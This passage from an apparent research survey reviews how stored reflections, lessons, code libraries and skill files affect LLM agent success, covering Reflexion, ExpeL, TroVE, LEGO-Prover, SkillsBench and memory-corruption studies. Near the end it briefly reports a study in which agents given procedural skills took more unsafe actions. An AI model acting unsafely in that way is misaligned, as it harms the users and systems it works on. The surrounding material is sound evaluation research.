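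The quality of the tests also affected the results on larger problem sets. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, incorrect code rarely passed the model's own tests, and Reflexion raised the success rate from 80% to 91%. On another set, MBPP, about 16% of the solutions that passed the model's tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77%, below the plain model's 80%. The plain model had only one attempt in both cases, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of reflection from that of extra attempts. Shinn and colleagues also reported that Reflexion didn't help a weaker model, which scored 26% on HumanEval with and without it. They stopped a test on a simulated online shop after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful.

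Later comparisons with plain retries are mixed. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports that reflection improved scores on an open-ended task, but 85% of the attempts after reflection repeated the original kind of failure. Some ways of prompting for reflection did no better than a plain retry. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), Reflexion scored lower than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest model, the reflection loop never ran because the model judged all its answers correct. Without a count of how often the agent reflected, its score would have been reported as a result about reflection.

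Reflection did much better in *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design algorithms for optimization problems. Of 119 failed first attempts, a single retry with reflection fixed 94, while a fresh attempt fixed 67. The model that wrote the reflection could read a judge's reasons for rejecting the first attempt, while fresh attempts started from the task alone. Given ten attempts, the agent without reflection matched what the reflecting agent had achieved in three, so reflection mostly reduced the number of attempts needed.

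### ExpeL

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses what an agent learned on one set of tasks to help it with others, whereas Reflexion's notes apply only to the task that produced them. The agent first practiced on training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it failed. GPT-4 then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, looked for patterns across successes on different tasks, and kept a list of general lessons, which the paper calls insights. GPT-4 could add or edit lessons and vote them up or down. Each lesson started with a count of two, and the harness deleted any lesson whose count fell to zero. On a new task, the agent had a single attempt, with the whole list in its context along with the successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks.

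Zhao and colleagues tested each kind of memory separately. GPT-3.5 chose the actions in every condition. The baseline was ReAct, an agent that alternates written reasoning with actions and sees a few fixed examples.

| Stored state | HotpotQA questions | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 28% | 40% |
| Retrieved trajectories only | 31% | 55% |
| Lessons only | 36% | 50% |
| Both | 39% | 59% |

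Adding lessons to trajectories gained 8 points on the questions and about 4.5 points, or about six of 134 tasks, on the household tasks. Trajectories helped more than lessons in the household game, where an agent can often copy a sequence of actions. Lessons helped more with the questions, where the facts change each time but advice about searching still applies. On a simulated shopping site, lessons alone scored 37% and trajectories alone scored 38%. With both kinds of memory, the agent solved more household tasks on its first attempt (59%) than a Reflexion agent did after three retries (54%).

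One ablation, much like a placebo, had the harness choose past successes at random instead of by similarity. The success rate on household tasks fell from 59% to 42.5%, close to the 40% of the agent with no memory. Random trajectories have the same format as relevant ones, so the benefit depended on having the right examples. Zhao and colleagues did not run a similar control for the lessons, such as loading irrelevant or scrambled ones. Later experimenters altered ExpeL's memory to test whether agents used what the lessons meant.

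Zhao and colleagues compared lessons from different writers on HotpotQA. GPT-4's lessons gave a 39% success rate, while human-written lessons and GPT-3.5's each gave 32%. The human-written list came from a careful study of the agent's mistakes, but it was a single list, so the comparison can't show that models generally write better lessons than people. The source material mattered as much as the writer. When GPT-4 also used the agent's reflections to write the lessons, the success rate dropped to 29%, barely above ReAct's 28%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some reflections contained invented explanations, which misled GPT-4.

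To test transfer, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the lessons from HotpotQA for FEVER, a set of factual claims that an agent checks against Wikipedia. ReAct alone judged 63% of the claims correctly. The rewritten lessons raised this to 65%, or to 70% if GPT-4 had also seen a few FEVER examples while rewriting them. The 7-point gain may not be transfer, because GPT-4 might have written equally good advice from the FEVER examples alone. They did not test that condition.

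### Counting reuse in TroVE and LEGO-Prover

By 2024, developers had applied the idea of a growing library to mathematics. TroVE answers competition problems by writing Python programs. For each problem, a small model writes 15 programs: five from scratch, five that define a new helper function for the library, and five that may use functions already in the library. TroVE then chooses the answer that the most programs print. TroVE reported 20% accuracy, compared with 12% for a baseline that always wrote from scratch.

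LEGO-Prover turns proofs in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. Its library holds lemmas, small proven results that can serve as steps in larger proofs. One group of processes uses these lemmas to attempt problems, while another proves new lemmas and modifies old ones. The LEGO-Prover paper reports higher accuracy than earlier systems and attributes the gain to the reusable lemmas.

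A system can score higher without reusing its library, so *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) searched the solutions for the stored lemmas. Verbatim use means that a lemma's exact text appears in a solution, and name use means that at least its name does. A lemma counts as used if it appears in one solution and as reused only if it appears in a second, so a lemma with n reuses appears in n + 1 solutions. The distinction matters because storing a lemma that serves only one problem saves no later work.

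LEGO-Prover produced more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them were in the prompts that led to successful proofs. Of these, one was reused verbatim and six had their names reused, each only once, and no lemma appeared in three solutions.

TroVE's developers had not released their logs, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE on 3,201 problems. Apart from import statements, the final libraries contained only 15 learned functions. Correct solutions reused two of them, `is_prime` twice and `is_perfect_square` once. Three reuses are too few to explain a gain of 8 percentage points.

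An agent might still learn from a lemma without copying it, as a programmer adapts an old script. LEGO-Prover's developers had argued that many lemmas worked in this way. To test the idea, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, defined a "soft" measure based on edit distance:

d = (words deleted + words replaced) / words in the lemma

Here d is the smallest number of changes that would make the lemma appear in the solution, divided by the lemma's length. Added words don't count, because a lemma is usually a small part of a proof. If a 20-word lemma appears with three words replaced, d = 0.15. Soft reuse means the same lemma has a close match in at least two solutions. The measure compares text, not ideas, so it can miss a borrowed argument. For example, if a proof restates `x^2 + y^2 >= 2 * x * y` with a and b in place of x and y, four of the nine symbols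 change and d is 0.44.

The new experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. The models sometimes used what they retrieved. Among 273 successful proofs, 19 contained a retrieved lemma verbatim and 67 contained at least the name of one. But none of the 843 lemmas in the prompts was reused verbatim. One lemma's name was reused, in a faulty step that an automatic correction then replaced.

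The soft measure showed the same pattern. Retrieved lemmas matched single solutions more closely than lemmas that were stored but not retrieved, which is evidence that the models borrowed from them. For matches in two or more solutions, the two groups did not differ significantly. This was partly because the search, for some problems, retrieved only lemmas that it retrieved for no other problem, which made reuse impossible.

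### Where the gains came from

If the libraries went almost unused, something else must have raised the scores. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues first tested this in 2024 by stopping TroVE from using its library while still letting it write 15 programs per problem. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, including number theory, where it went from 25.8% to 29.0%. It fell slightly in geometry, where the library held nothing but import statements. They also gave each LEGO-Prover problem its own library, so that lemmas could not pass between problems. In two runs on 12 problems, this version solved one problem fewer than the original. Twelve problems offer few chances for sharing, so this result is weaker than the one for TroVE.

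The 2024 audit suggested that majority voting and self-correction might explain the gains. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) found a simpler reason, which was that the original baseline had apparently written one program per problem while TroVE wrote 15. With 15 programs and the same voting, the baseline scored 24% instead of 12%. More samples help because correct programs print the same answer while wrong ones often print different answers, so the correct answer can get the most votes even if most programs are wrong.

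Sesterhenn and colleagues also corrected an error in how TroVE's code chose the winning answer, which raised TroVE's score from 22% to 25%. Its remaining one-point advantage over the baseline was not statistically significant. Even with perfect selection among the 15 answers, TroVE would have reached 44% and the baseline 43%. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, with only preliminary checks outside this set of problems.

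LEGO-Prover had a similar advantage. Its developers gave it and its baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, the same number of attempts at each problem, but ignored the cost of building the library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimated that an attempt by LEGO-Prover cost about 6 times as much as one by Draft-Sketch-Prove with the GPT-4o models, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table compares success rates at equal numbers of attempts and at equal cost, on the full test set or on random samples of it.

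| Model and sample | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full set | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% of set | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% of set | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% of set | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

LEGO-Prover's advantage over the baseline with GPT-4o and o3-mini disappears at equal cost. This comparison limited LEGO-Prover to a few attempts, which could be unfair because a library may need time to grow. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also gave the baseline more attempts, until its cost matched that of a full LEGO-Prover run. The baseline still did as well or better with both GPT-4o models. They couldn't afford to extend the o3-mini runs that far.

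### What the audits imply for Voyager

The audits don't show that Voyager's library went unused, because Minecraft tasks share more steps than competition mathematics problems do. Almost every Minecraft tool requires wood, and most of the better ones require a furnace. Standard Python packages already cover much of what the mathematics problems have in common. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that these problems may have given the systems little to reuse. They also cite DynaSaur, an agent for more general tasks whose developers reported high scores with little direct reuse, so the pattern isn't confined to mathematics.

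The objection about computation applies less to Voyager's experiments, because both arms had the same limit on rounds of prompting. But a round with the library uses more tokens, since the prompt includes up to five functions, and building the library also takes computation. In the new world, the library saved an average of about 11 rounds per task. If it took 160 rounds to build, it would save that many after about 15 tasks of that kind, not counting the longer prompts. The test had only four tasks, but an agent that keeps playing would soon reach 15.

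The audits show that a better score is not enough to infer reuse, but claims that Voyager's agent builds on its earlier skills rest mainly on that inference. Testing those claims would require counting how often successful programs call stored functions, over many more than three runs. A placebo arm could load five irrelevant functions of the same length. Another arm could let GPT-4 read the relevant functions but not call them, which would show whether the functions help as callable code or only as examples.

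## How much skill files raise or lower task success

On SkillsBench, a public benchmark for skill files, agents succeeded about 16 percentage points more often when they had a carefully written skill that fit the task. With these skills, agents went from almost certain failure to almost certain success on some tasks but did worse on others. Skills that models wrote from memory just before starting a task gave no benefit on average.

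### SkillsBench

For *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited researchers and engineers to contribute tasks from professional work, and accepted 86 of 322 submissions. The tasks include auditing a program's dependencies for security flaws and analyzing congestion prices in an electricity market. Each task came with instructions, data, a reference solution, one or more skills and a program that checks the result. Contributors estimated that a typical specialist would need more than an hour for 69 of the tasks.

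Two tasks didn't work in the test setup, so the results cover the other 84. In the no-skill arm, the agent received only the instructions. In the curated arm, it also had the contributor's skills, but the instructions didn't mention them, so the agent had to find and open them. In the self-written arm, the agent had to write one to five skill documents before solving the task. Li and colleagues ran seven combinations of model and harness, usually with five attempts per task in the first two arms and three in the last, for a total of 7,308 trajectories. An attempt succeeded only if its output passed every check.

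| Model | No skill | Curated skills | Change in points | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3% | 48.7% | +17.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 45.3% | +23.3 | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 44.7% | +14.1 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 44.5% | +13.9 | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.6% | 41.2% | +13.6 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 31.8% | +14.5 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 27.7% | +16.7 | 11.0% |
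| Average | 24.3% | 40.6% | +16.2 | 21.0% |

Curated skills helped every model, and Haiku 4.5 with skills outscored the larger Opus 4.5 without them. Self-written skills lowered the average by 1.3 points for the five models that Li and colleagues tested with them. The effect of curated skills varied much more by field than by model:

| Field | Tasks | No skill | Curated skills | Change in points |
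|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2 | 34.2% | 86.1% | +51.9 |
| Manufacturing | 3 | 1.0% | 42.9% | +41.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 8 | 20.8% | 44.0% | +23.2 |
| Natural science | 12 | 23.1% | 44.9% | +21.9 |
| Energy | 3 | 29.5% | 47.5% | +17.9 |
| Office work | 14 | 24.7% | 42.5% | +17.8 |
| Finance | 8 | 12.5% | 27.6% | +15.1 |
| Media | 11 | 23.8% | 37.6% | +13.9 |
| Robotics | 5 | 20.0% | 27.0% | +7.0 |
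| Mathematics | 2 | 41.3% | 47.3% | +6.0 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 34.4% | 38.9% | +4.5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills add less in software engineering and mathematics because models see so much of both in training. But the two fields with the largest gains have only five tasks between them, and Evaluating Evals argues in *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the benchmark, that the two healthcare tasks can't support a general claim about that field. Without those five tasks, the overall average gain would still be about 14.5 points.

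Individual tasks varied even more. Success on a task about counting coins in the game Mario rose from 2.9% to 88.6% with skills, but 16 of the 84 tasks had lower success rates with them. The largest drop, 39.3 points on a task about merging taxonomies, is too big to plausibly be due to chance. The next largest were 14.3, 12.9 and 11.4 points. With about 35 attempts per task in each condition, the standard error of such a difference can be as large as 12 points, so chance could explain many of the smaller drops. Skills can also cause real drops, for example when their assumptions don't fit the task, as Dong and colleagues describe.

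### How far the average applies

Li and colleagues measured the 16.2-point gain on tasks they chose because skills should help with them. They rejected tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance, and reviewers tested agents with and without the skills before accepting a task. The skills also averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills. Li and colleagues call this an optimistic scenario.

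The skills also fit their tasks closely, because the same contributor usually wrote both. The rules barred task-specific values from the skills, and an automated check looked for leaks. Even so, Evaluating Evals found that the skill for a task on hedge fund holdings included a script for comparing the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters the task covered. The script didn't contain the answer, but success on this task rose by 74.3 points with the skill. The benchmark therefore measures the value of having the right skill. Installing a public skill on a related topic may help much less, or even lower scores, as in Yang and Fan's experiment.

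SkillsBench has no placebo arm, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Extra text alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because irrelevant text left scores unchanged or lowered them in most of the placebo experiments described earlier. It is less clear whether the result extends to work that a program can't check. The benchmark has no legal tasks, for instance, and no tasks that depend on judgments such as whether a contract clause is enforceable.

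### Results for newer models

The average gain has barely changed with newer models. *SkillsBench v1.1*, the current version of BenchFlow's benchmark, covers 87 tasks and 21 models. According to the June 2026 release announcement (reposted by onusoz, 2026), the developers corrected errors in the earlier tasks, and curated skills now raise the average success rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. The developers also now track how often agents use their available skills. Recent leading configurations use them 90–99% of the time, compared with about half the time for older ones.

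The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, models and scoring all changed. Li and colleagues originally counted attempts that ran out of time as failures, but BenchFlow leaves them out. That difference affects the measured gain if skills make an agent faster or slower.

Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a separate leaderboard last updated on November 19, runs each model on each task three times with skills and three times without. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the highest score with skills, 69.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 61.6%. Vals AI displays gains for ten models, from 17.6 to 25.4 points. These are listed by size, so they may be the largest gains among the 36 entries rather than typical ones. Skills can still help a fairly strong model. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 21.0 points to reach 65.9%, which implies that it solved about 45% of the tasks without skills.

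### Presenting the same skill in different ways

Li and colleagues also concluded that focused skills work better than exhaustive ones. Tasks with two or three skills gained 18.6 points, while tasks with four or more gained 5.9. Skills that they classed as detailed added 18.8 points, while the longest, most comprehensive ones were associated with a loss of 2.9. But these comparisons are between different tasks, and a task that comes with four skills may be harder to help with.

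*Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* reports a better-controlled test. Each model attempted each of 30 SkillsBench tasks five times with the original skill and five times with each of the four rewritten versions described earlier.

| Version of the skill | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| Abstract principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
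| Procedure | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Procedure with a worked example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Step-by-step checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Every version of the skill file raised task success compared with having no skill file, by 18.0 to 36.0 points, and none of the ten 95% intervals includes zero. The differences between versions were much smaller. Checklists did 0.7 points better than abstract principles with GPT-5.5 (interval −10.0 to +12.0) and 6.7 points worse with DeepSeek (−14.7 to +0.7). Adding a worked example raised success by 0.7 and 1.3 points, but these gains could easily be chance.

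With 30 tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 8 to 16 points, depending on the comparison, so it can't show that presentation is irrelevant. GPT-5.5 did 5.3 to 9.3 points worse with the rewritten skills than with the originals. The uncertainty intervals for these differences include zero, but the rewriting may have removed something useful, such as the order or emphasis of the instructions. Still, having the content affected task success far more than the level of detail in which the model read it.

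### A null result on security exercises

Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, reanalyzed 180 runs of an agent on 15 capture-the-flag exercises, in which it had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and security tools that returned structured results. Only the documentation in its context varied, and there were three attempts per exercise with each version:

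| Documentation | Tokens | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 77.8% | 20.1 min |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 82.2% | 19.1 min |
| Attack procedures | 17,253 | 84.4% | 18.5 min |
| Everything combined | 36,001 | 86.7% | 17.1 min |

The full documentation raised success by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval of −6.8 to +24.6. A test for a steady upward trend across the four versions gave p = 0.25. These documents served the same purpose as skill files, although they weren't formal skill files and the harness loaded all of the text at the start instead of letting the agent open what it needed.

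Chacko and colleagues propose that skills help less when the environment gives the agent fast, precise and consistent feedback. In the order-export example, suppose the page displayed "filters not applied" whenever an agent pressed Export too early. The agent would correct its mistake within seconds, and a skill warning about the Apply button would add little. Security tools give this kind of feedback, and a captured flag immediately confirms success. On SkillsBench, by contrast, the final checks run only after the agent has finished.

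The hypothesis is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it, because the quality of the feedback never varied. The result doesn't even show that skills helped less than usual, since the interval includes SkillsBench's average of 16.2. The agent was already solving 77.8% of the exercises, so no documentation could have added more than 22.2 points. Li and colleagues adjust for this limit by dividing a gain by the largest gain possible:

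g = (success with skills − success without) / (100% − success without)

By this measure, the full documentation achieved 8.9/22.2, or 40% of the possible improvement, compared with an average of 21.5% on SkillsBench. The measure can exaggerate small gains near the ceiling, but this result is no evidence that the documentation was unusually ineffective. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that a ceiling effect could explain their result. They propose running the same tasks with structured tool results and with raw text, and predict that skills will help more with raw text. They also predict that skills will still help where they supply something the agent can't learn from the environment, such as a professional convention.

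They add that even a real gain of 8.9 points wouldn't justify 61 times as many tokens of documentation. But this ratio leaves out the tokens the agent used during each run. Runs with the full documentation were three minutes shorter on average, although that difference could be chance. More documentation wasn't always better. On one exercise that required measuring response times, the agent succeeded in two of three attempts with the attack procedures and in one of three with everything combined. The extra lessons had steered it toward an unsuitable technique, but three attempts are too few to establish a pattern.

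### Skills that models write

The self-written arm supports the claim that models can't reliably write useful skills before trying a task and without source material. Li and colleagues concluded more broadly that models can't reliably write the procedures they benefit from reading. Under the experiment's conditions, the skills could contain only what the model already knew. Many were vague, advising the use of the pandas library for data processing, for example, without explaining how. Writing them also used up some of a limited number of turns.

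*MMG2Skill* (2026) describes a system that turns public guides into skills. These skills raised scores in all 18 combinations of model and task area, by up to 33 points. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), model-written skills often beat handcrafted ones on workplace tasks that a model answered in a single call.

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write skills for each task from records of five earlier attempts. The mix of attempts ranged from all successes to all failures. New agents then attempted the same tasks. The table shows results for the two extremes on SkillsBench and two sets of command-line tasks.

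| Model and benchmark | No skill | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
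| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

Skills written from successful attempts raised task success in all six cases, by 11 to 29 points, while skills written from failed attempts lowered it in all six, by 2 to 11 points. The model writing the skills was told to leave out task-specific paths and data, but its successors faced the same tasks. The results therefore show that a model can pass on a solution that worked, but not that its skills would help with new tasks.

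Task success was also higher when the skill's writer was given the outcomes of the attempts. When the writer worked from three successful and two failed Gemini attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, success was 74.6% with the outcomes and 40.0% without them. But the gap was similar, 79.2% compared with 42.3%, when all five attempts had succeeded and there were no failures to set aside. Part of the effect may therefore come from something else, such as the different wording of the two prompts or chance differences between skills.

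### Missing knowledge or a steadier procedure

A skill may help in two main ways, by supplying knowledge that the model lacks or by making the model more reliable at a procedure it could already attempt. If an agent has no way to learn that the shop's filters need the Apply button, it will fail at the export every time until a skill supplies that fact. If it knows about the button but often forgets to press it, it might succeed four times in ten, and a numbered list could help it press the button more consistently.

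Jiang and colleagues favor the second explanation. They compared 528 sets of three runs: one without stored state, one with cleaned-up trajectories in its context, and one with a skill made from the same trajectories. A language model read each set and classified what the skill had done. In 65.7% of cases it chose "procedural anchor", meaning that the skill gave a usable sequence of steps, checks or tools. In 4.5% it chose "knowledge injection", meaning that the skill supplied concrete domain knowledge the agent lacked. The other options were that the skill warned about a pitfall, had no meaningful use, or did harm.

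This split doesn't show how often skills supply missing knowledge in general. Jiang and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed without help, which excluded any task that was impossible without some missing fact. The skills came from the agent's own attempts, so outside knowledge had few ways to enter. The categories also overlap, because a procedure new to the model would count as an anchor.

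The classifications may not be reliable either. The same judge also classified how each run ended, and it labeled 10.4% of the runs without a skill as "skill-guided success". A person checked the taxonomy behind those labels against sample trajectories, but did not check the split between anchoring and knowledge.

The labels also describe how an agent used a skill, but they don't show whether the skill caused its success. In the 528 sets, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with a skill and 59.1% without one, a difference of 2.8 points (interval −2.3 to +8.0), so most of the successes with a skill would probably have happened without it. This estimate is rough because it apparently reuses one no-skill run per task in all six mixtures, which leaves only 88 separate no-skill runs. Across all attempts with the same model, the average success rate was about 55% without a skill and 66% with one.

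The failures that became less common are better evidence that skills steady an agent. Problems setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, and outputs in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%, while errors in the algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. The form of the guidance also mattered, since agents with skills did 6.1 points better than agents with the cleaned-up trajectories the skills came from (interval +0.8 to +11.4). Agents with the trajectories ran out of time in 10.6% of runs, compared with 4.4% for agents with skills.

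An orderly list of steps isn't enough to make an agent more reliable. On 26 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gemini succeeded in 50.0% of attempts without help, 47.7% with a short plan based on the instructions, and 79.2% with a skill drawn from successful attempts. Like the short plan, the self-written skills in SkillsBench failed to help. The useful skills contained steps that had already worked, so they gave the agent knowledge as well as a plan.

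In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the two explanations are hard to separate. An agent had to speed up a shop's checkout, which fetched a user record, some settings and a profile that depended on the user record. With the cleaned-up trajectories, the agent fetched the first two together and then the profile, and the checkout took 915 milliseconds, over the 800-millisecond limit. With the skill, the agent followed its advice to start a dependent request as soon as its prerequisite arrived, and the checkout took about 712 milliseconds. The model was able to write this code, but it may not have thought of the arrangement without the advice.

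Missing knowledge is the better explanation where agents almost never succeed without the skill. SkillCenter's hidden-rule tasks are the clearest case, because every model scored zero until it had the right file. *MMG2Skill* gives a more natural example, in which agents had to make sticks from bamboo in a game. Without a skill, they kept looking for wood until they ran out of steps, while agents with a skill based on a public guide used the bamboo recipe. Success on the manufacturing tasks in SkillsBench rose from 1.0% to 42.9% with skills, which also fits, although agents might have failed without them for some other reason, such as formatting.

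In the presentation experiment, checklists had no clear advantage over abstract principles with either model. This also suggests that skills help mainly through their content, not by keeping an agent on a fixed sequence of steps. The procedural part of a skill may matter more for conduct. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents took more unsafe actions when given only the procedure than when given only the description.

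The idea that a skill steadies a model fits best where the model already succeeds some of the time and fails through errors in setup, formatting or running services. A more reliable model should need the skill less in those cases. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* advises developers to retest their skills on new models, because a model that passes without the skill may no longer need it. Even a very capable model still needs a skill to follow a private convention that it has no other way to learn.

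## Whether successors use the meaning of stored lessons or only past trajectories

A lesson that an agent writes for its successors is useful only if they act on what it means. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (ICML 2026), Zhao and colleagues, a different group from ExpeL's, damaged agents' memories in controlled ways and measured the change in success. Damaging trajectories usually lowered success a lot, while damaging lessons often made little difference. They conclude that agents rely on raw experience but often disregard or misinterpret condensed experience. In other experiments, successors depended heavily on written lessons, so the conclusion probably applies to the kind of lessons these systems write and not to condensed experience in general.

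Zhao and colleagues tested four memory systems, with 13 models and 9 sets of tasks according to their conference abstract. ExpeL gives the agent its list of lessons and the most similar successful trajectories. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a compact memory of strategies, partial solutions and code fragments, which the model revises after every task. It also retrieves three similar past questions with their answers. ReasoningBank stores no trajectories and retrieves three lessons per task, each with a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice. G-Memory gives teams of agents a shared store of lessons, reference trajectories that people selected in advance, and trajectories that the team recorded.

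### Damaging a memory in different ways

Suppose the successor in the order-export example loads one trajectory and one lesson. The trajectory has three steps: (1) set the dates to March 1–31; (2) press Apply, and the page shows 412 rows; (3) press Export, and the file has 412 rows. The lesson is "Filters take effect only after Apply. Check the row count before exporting." Each has a heading in the prompt, such as "Here are some examples:". The experimenters' changes would look like this:

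| Change | Trajectory | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Heading with nothing under it | Heading with nothing under it |
| Shuffle | Steps in the order 3, 1, 2 | – |
| Corrupt | – | "Filters take [CORRUPTED] only after Apply. Check the row [CORRUPTED] before exporting." |
| Irrelevant | A trajectory about renaming a newsletter | "Music can express many emotions." |
| Filler | – | `%%% ... ###` |

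In another condition, they removed the heading too. Emptying tests whether the agent needs the content or only the layout of the prompt. Shuffling keeps every word of a trajectory but scrambles the order of events. Shuffling has no counterpart for lessons because they don't depend on order.

Corrupting a lesson is a weak test of whether successors use its meaning. In the published example, corruption replaces or drops a few words and adds error markers, but most of the advice remains readable. A successor could still learn from the damaged lesson above that it has to press Apply, so an unchanged success rate wouldn't show that it had ignored the lesson. Replacing the lesson with irrelevant text or filler is a better test because it removes all of the advice.

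The irrelevant trajectories may have the opposite problem. In the published example, a question about the birthplace of Clara Novello's father is followed by searches for two mathematicians and the answer "yes". A trajectory like this demonstrates bad behavior, so it could mislead the agent as well as deprive it of a useful example.

### The effect on success

The largest contrast between lessons and trajectories comes from G-Memory on 134 household tasks. Agents running Qwen3-235B solved 78.4% of the tasks with an intact memory. They solved 47.8%, or 41 fewer tasks, with irrelevant reference trajectories, and 71.6% with the team's own recorded trajectories emptied. Replacing the lessons with filler lowered the rate only to 77.6%, a difference of one task. With GPT-5.2, a newer model, shuffling the team's own trajectories lowered the rate from 75.4% to 47.0%.

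ExpeL showed a similar pattern with six Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models solved more tasks but were no more sensitive to damaged lessons. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ExpeL scored 53% on 100 HotpotQA questions, and 47% to 56% with the changes to its lessons. Differences of three to six questions could easily be due to chance, so this result rules out a large effect of the lessons but not a modest one.

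Trajectories might have overshadowed the lessons in these systems. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. They ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four sites from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four sites. Corrupting them, or replacing them with irrelevant text or filler, had a negligible effect or slightly raised success. Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models were also largely insensitive to these changes. The lessons seemed to help, but not because of their advice. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the presence or format of a block of text may have been enough.

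The results for trajectories are also hard to interpret, because ExpeL's trajectories double as demonstrations of how to act. An agent without them may fail because it doesn't know how to write a valid command. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the commands in trajectories can matter. On the same 134 household tasks, the model Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 72.4% of the time without retrieved memories and 20.1% with successful trajectories that contained outdated commands. Correcting 19 of the 877 lines raised success to 82.1%. Cutting the uncorrected trajectories from about 15,400 tokens to 2,000 raised it only to 23.1%, so length wasn't the main problem. A bare list of actions, averaging 290 tokens, gave 79.1%. The agent depended on its trajectories, but largely as a source of commands to copy.

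### Failures that lessons caused

Zhao and colleagues propose three reasons why lessons had so little influence, beginning with the lessons themselves. Many are vague. One of their examples advises the agent to look up the exact name when search results conflict, which a capable model would probably do anyway. Others don't fit the task. To see what goes wrong, they examined tasks that a ReasoningBank agent solved without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three kinds:

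| Model | Failure | Shopping | Content management | Forum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Distraction | 45.2% | 40.9% | 26.7% | 18.8% |
| | Wrong assumption | 32.3% | 27.3% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| | Premature conclusion | 22.6% | 31.8% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Distraction | 79.2% | 75.0% | 61.9% | 74.1% |
| | Wrong assumption | 8.3% | 12.5% | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| | Premature conclusion | 12.5% | 12.5% | 28.6% | 14.8% |
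| Qwen3-14B | Distraction | 74.3% | 86.7% | 60.9% | 72.7% |
| | Wrong assumption | 11.4% | 6.7% | 0% | 9.1% |
| | Premature conclusion | 14.3% | 6.7% | 39.1% | 18.2% |

Distraction means the lesson drew the agent away from what the user wanted. A wrong assumption is a belief about the site that the agent took from the lesson instead of checking the page. A premature conclusion means the agent skipped a check or stopped early. Most of the Qwen models' failures were distractions, while Gemini's failures were more evenly spread.

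In one example of a wrong assumption, the agent had to list a shop's Anker chargers. It typed a search but didn't submit it, and saw unrelated products. A lesson covered what to do when search results are incomplete, so the agent told the user it had found no chargers. Without the lessons, it pressed Enter and found several.

Another example suggests that some labels are wrong. A user asked about the refund for an order canceled in 2022. The agent without lessons reported $365.42 for order 170, and the evaluation marked this correct. But a transcript from a different task shows that the customer placed order 170 in May 2023. The evaluation marked the answer from the agent with lessons wrong, although that agent had at least chosen an order from October 2022. Since ReasoningBank uses a language model to judge success, other failures in the table may be mislabeled too.

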